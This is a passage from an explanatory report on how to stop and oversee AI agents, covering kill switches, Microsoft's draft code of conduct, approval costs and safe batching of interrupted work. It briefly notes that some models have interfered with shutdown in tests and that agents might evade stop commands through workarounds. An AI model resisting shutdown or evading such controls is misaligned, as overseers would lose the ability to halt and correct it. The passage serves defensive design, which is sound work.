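Several companies have put some of these controls into products or rules for agents. Tencent Cloud runs each agent session in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can shut down and clear as a whole. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can stop or redirect the agent as it works. Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbid them from disabling the "back" key or the function that ends a program. Singapore's media development authority, in a case study on OpenClaw, recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with.

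Other commitments concern the model's own behaviour. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it develops itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft would require these models never to resist correction or shutdown. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use the code in training afterwards. It intends the code to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

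The draft also counts any violation of the code as a failure. Developers often train agents by rewarding finished tasks, so giving an agent full marks for a task it finished after evading a stop command would encourage evasion. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent should get no marks, but this works only if the grader notices the evasion.

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so developers have reason to train models to accept it. But like any trained behaviour, accepting shutdown may fail in unfamiliar conditions. A buyer can check a stop mechanism enforced outside the model much as it would check other software, by triggering it at many different moments. A promise about the model's behaviour is harder to check because it covers situations that nobody has tried.

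Training and enforced stops also compensate for each other's weaknesses. An enforced stop blocks only the workarounds its designers thought of. If training makes a model readily accept shutdown, the model is less likely to use a workaround they missed, and the enforced stop still works if the model misunderstands.

### What intervention costs

Approvals slow the work down. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions in four hours, and a person needs two minutes to respond to each request. Approving every action would add more than 13 hours. If only ten actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about those, approval would add 20 minutes.

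If the model decides which actions are irreversible, the safeguard again depends on the model. Ordinary code can recognise obvious cases, such as commands that delete, pay or send, but it may miss a harmless-looking change that triggers another action, such as an edit to an address in a database that sends a parcel to the wrong house.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an agent is moving 6,000 appointments from a clinic's old calendar to a new one, and somebody stops it halfway. Each calendar now has half the appointments, so a receptionist who looks at only one will see booked times as free. The clinic would have been better off if the agent had never started, or if it had finished, even with a few dozen appointments wrong.

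Developers can reduce this problem by dividing the work into batches that each leave the system in a usable state. If each batch moves all of one doctor's appointments, a stop between batches leaves every doctor with one complete calendar. Google Cloud similarly recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo each group as a unit.

If an agent finishes its current batch before stopping, and a batch takes 40 seconds, it may continue for up to 40 seconds after the stop command. That delay is acceptable when the agent is handling appointments, but not when it is sending patients' records to strangers. The operator needs one control that stops the agent after the current batch and another that stops it immediately. Makers of industrial machines offer a similar choice between braking a motor to a halt and cutting its power.

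A pause can also do harm if it lasts too long. A paused agent may have locked records that other people need, or reserved seats that the airline will release after 20 minutes. The software can reverse the unfinished work after a set time limit. To choose that limit, the clinic could run the agent on a copy of its calendar, interrupt it at random moments and see what state it leaves the copy in.
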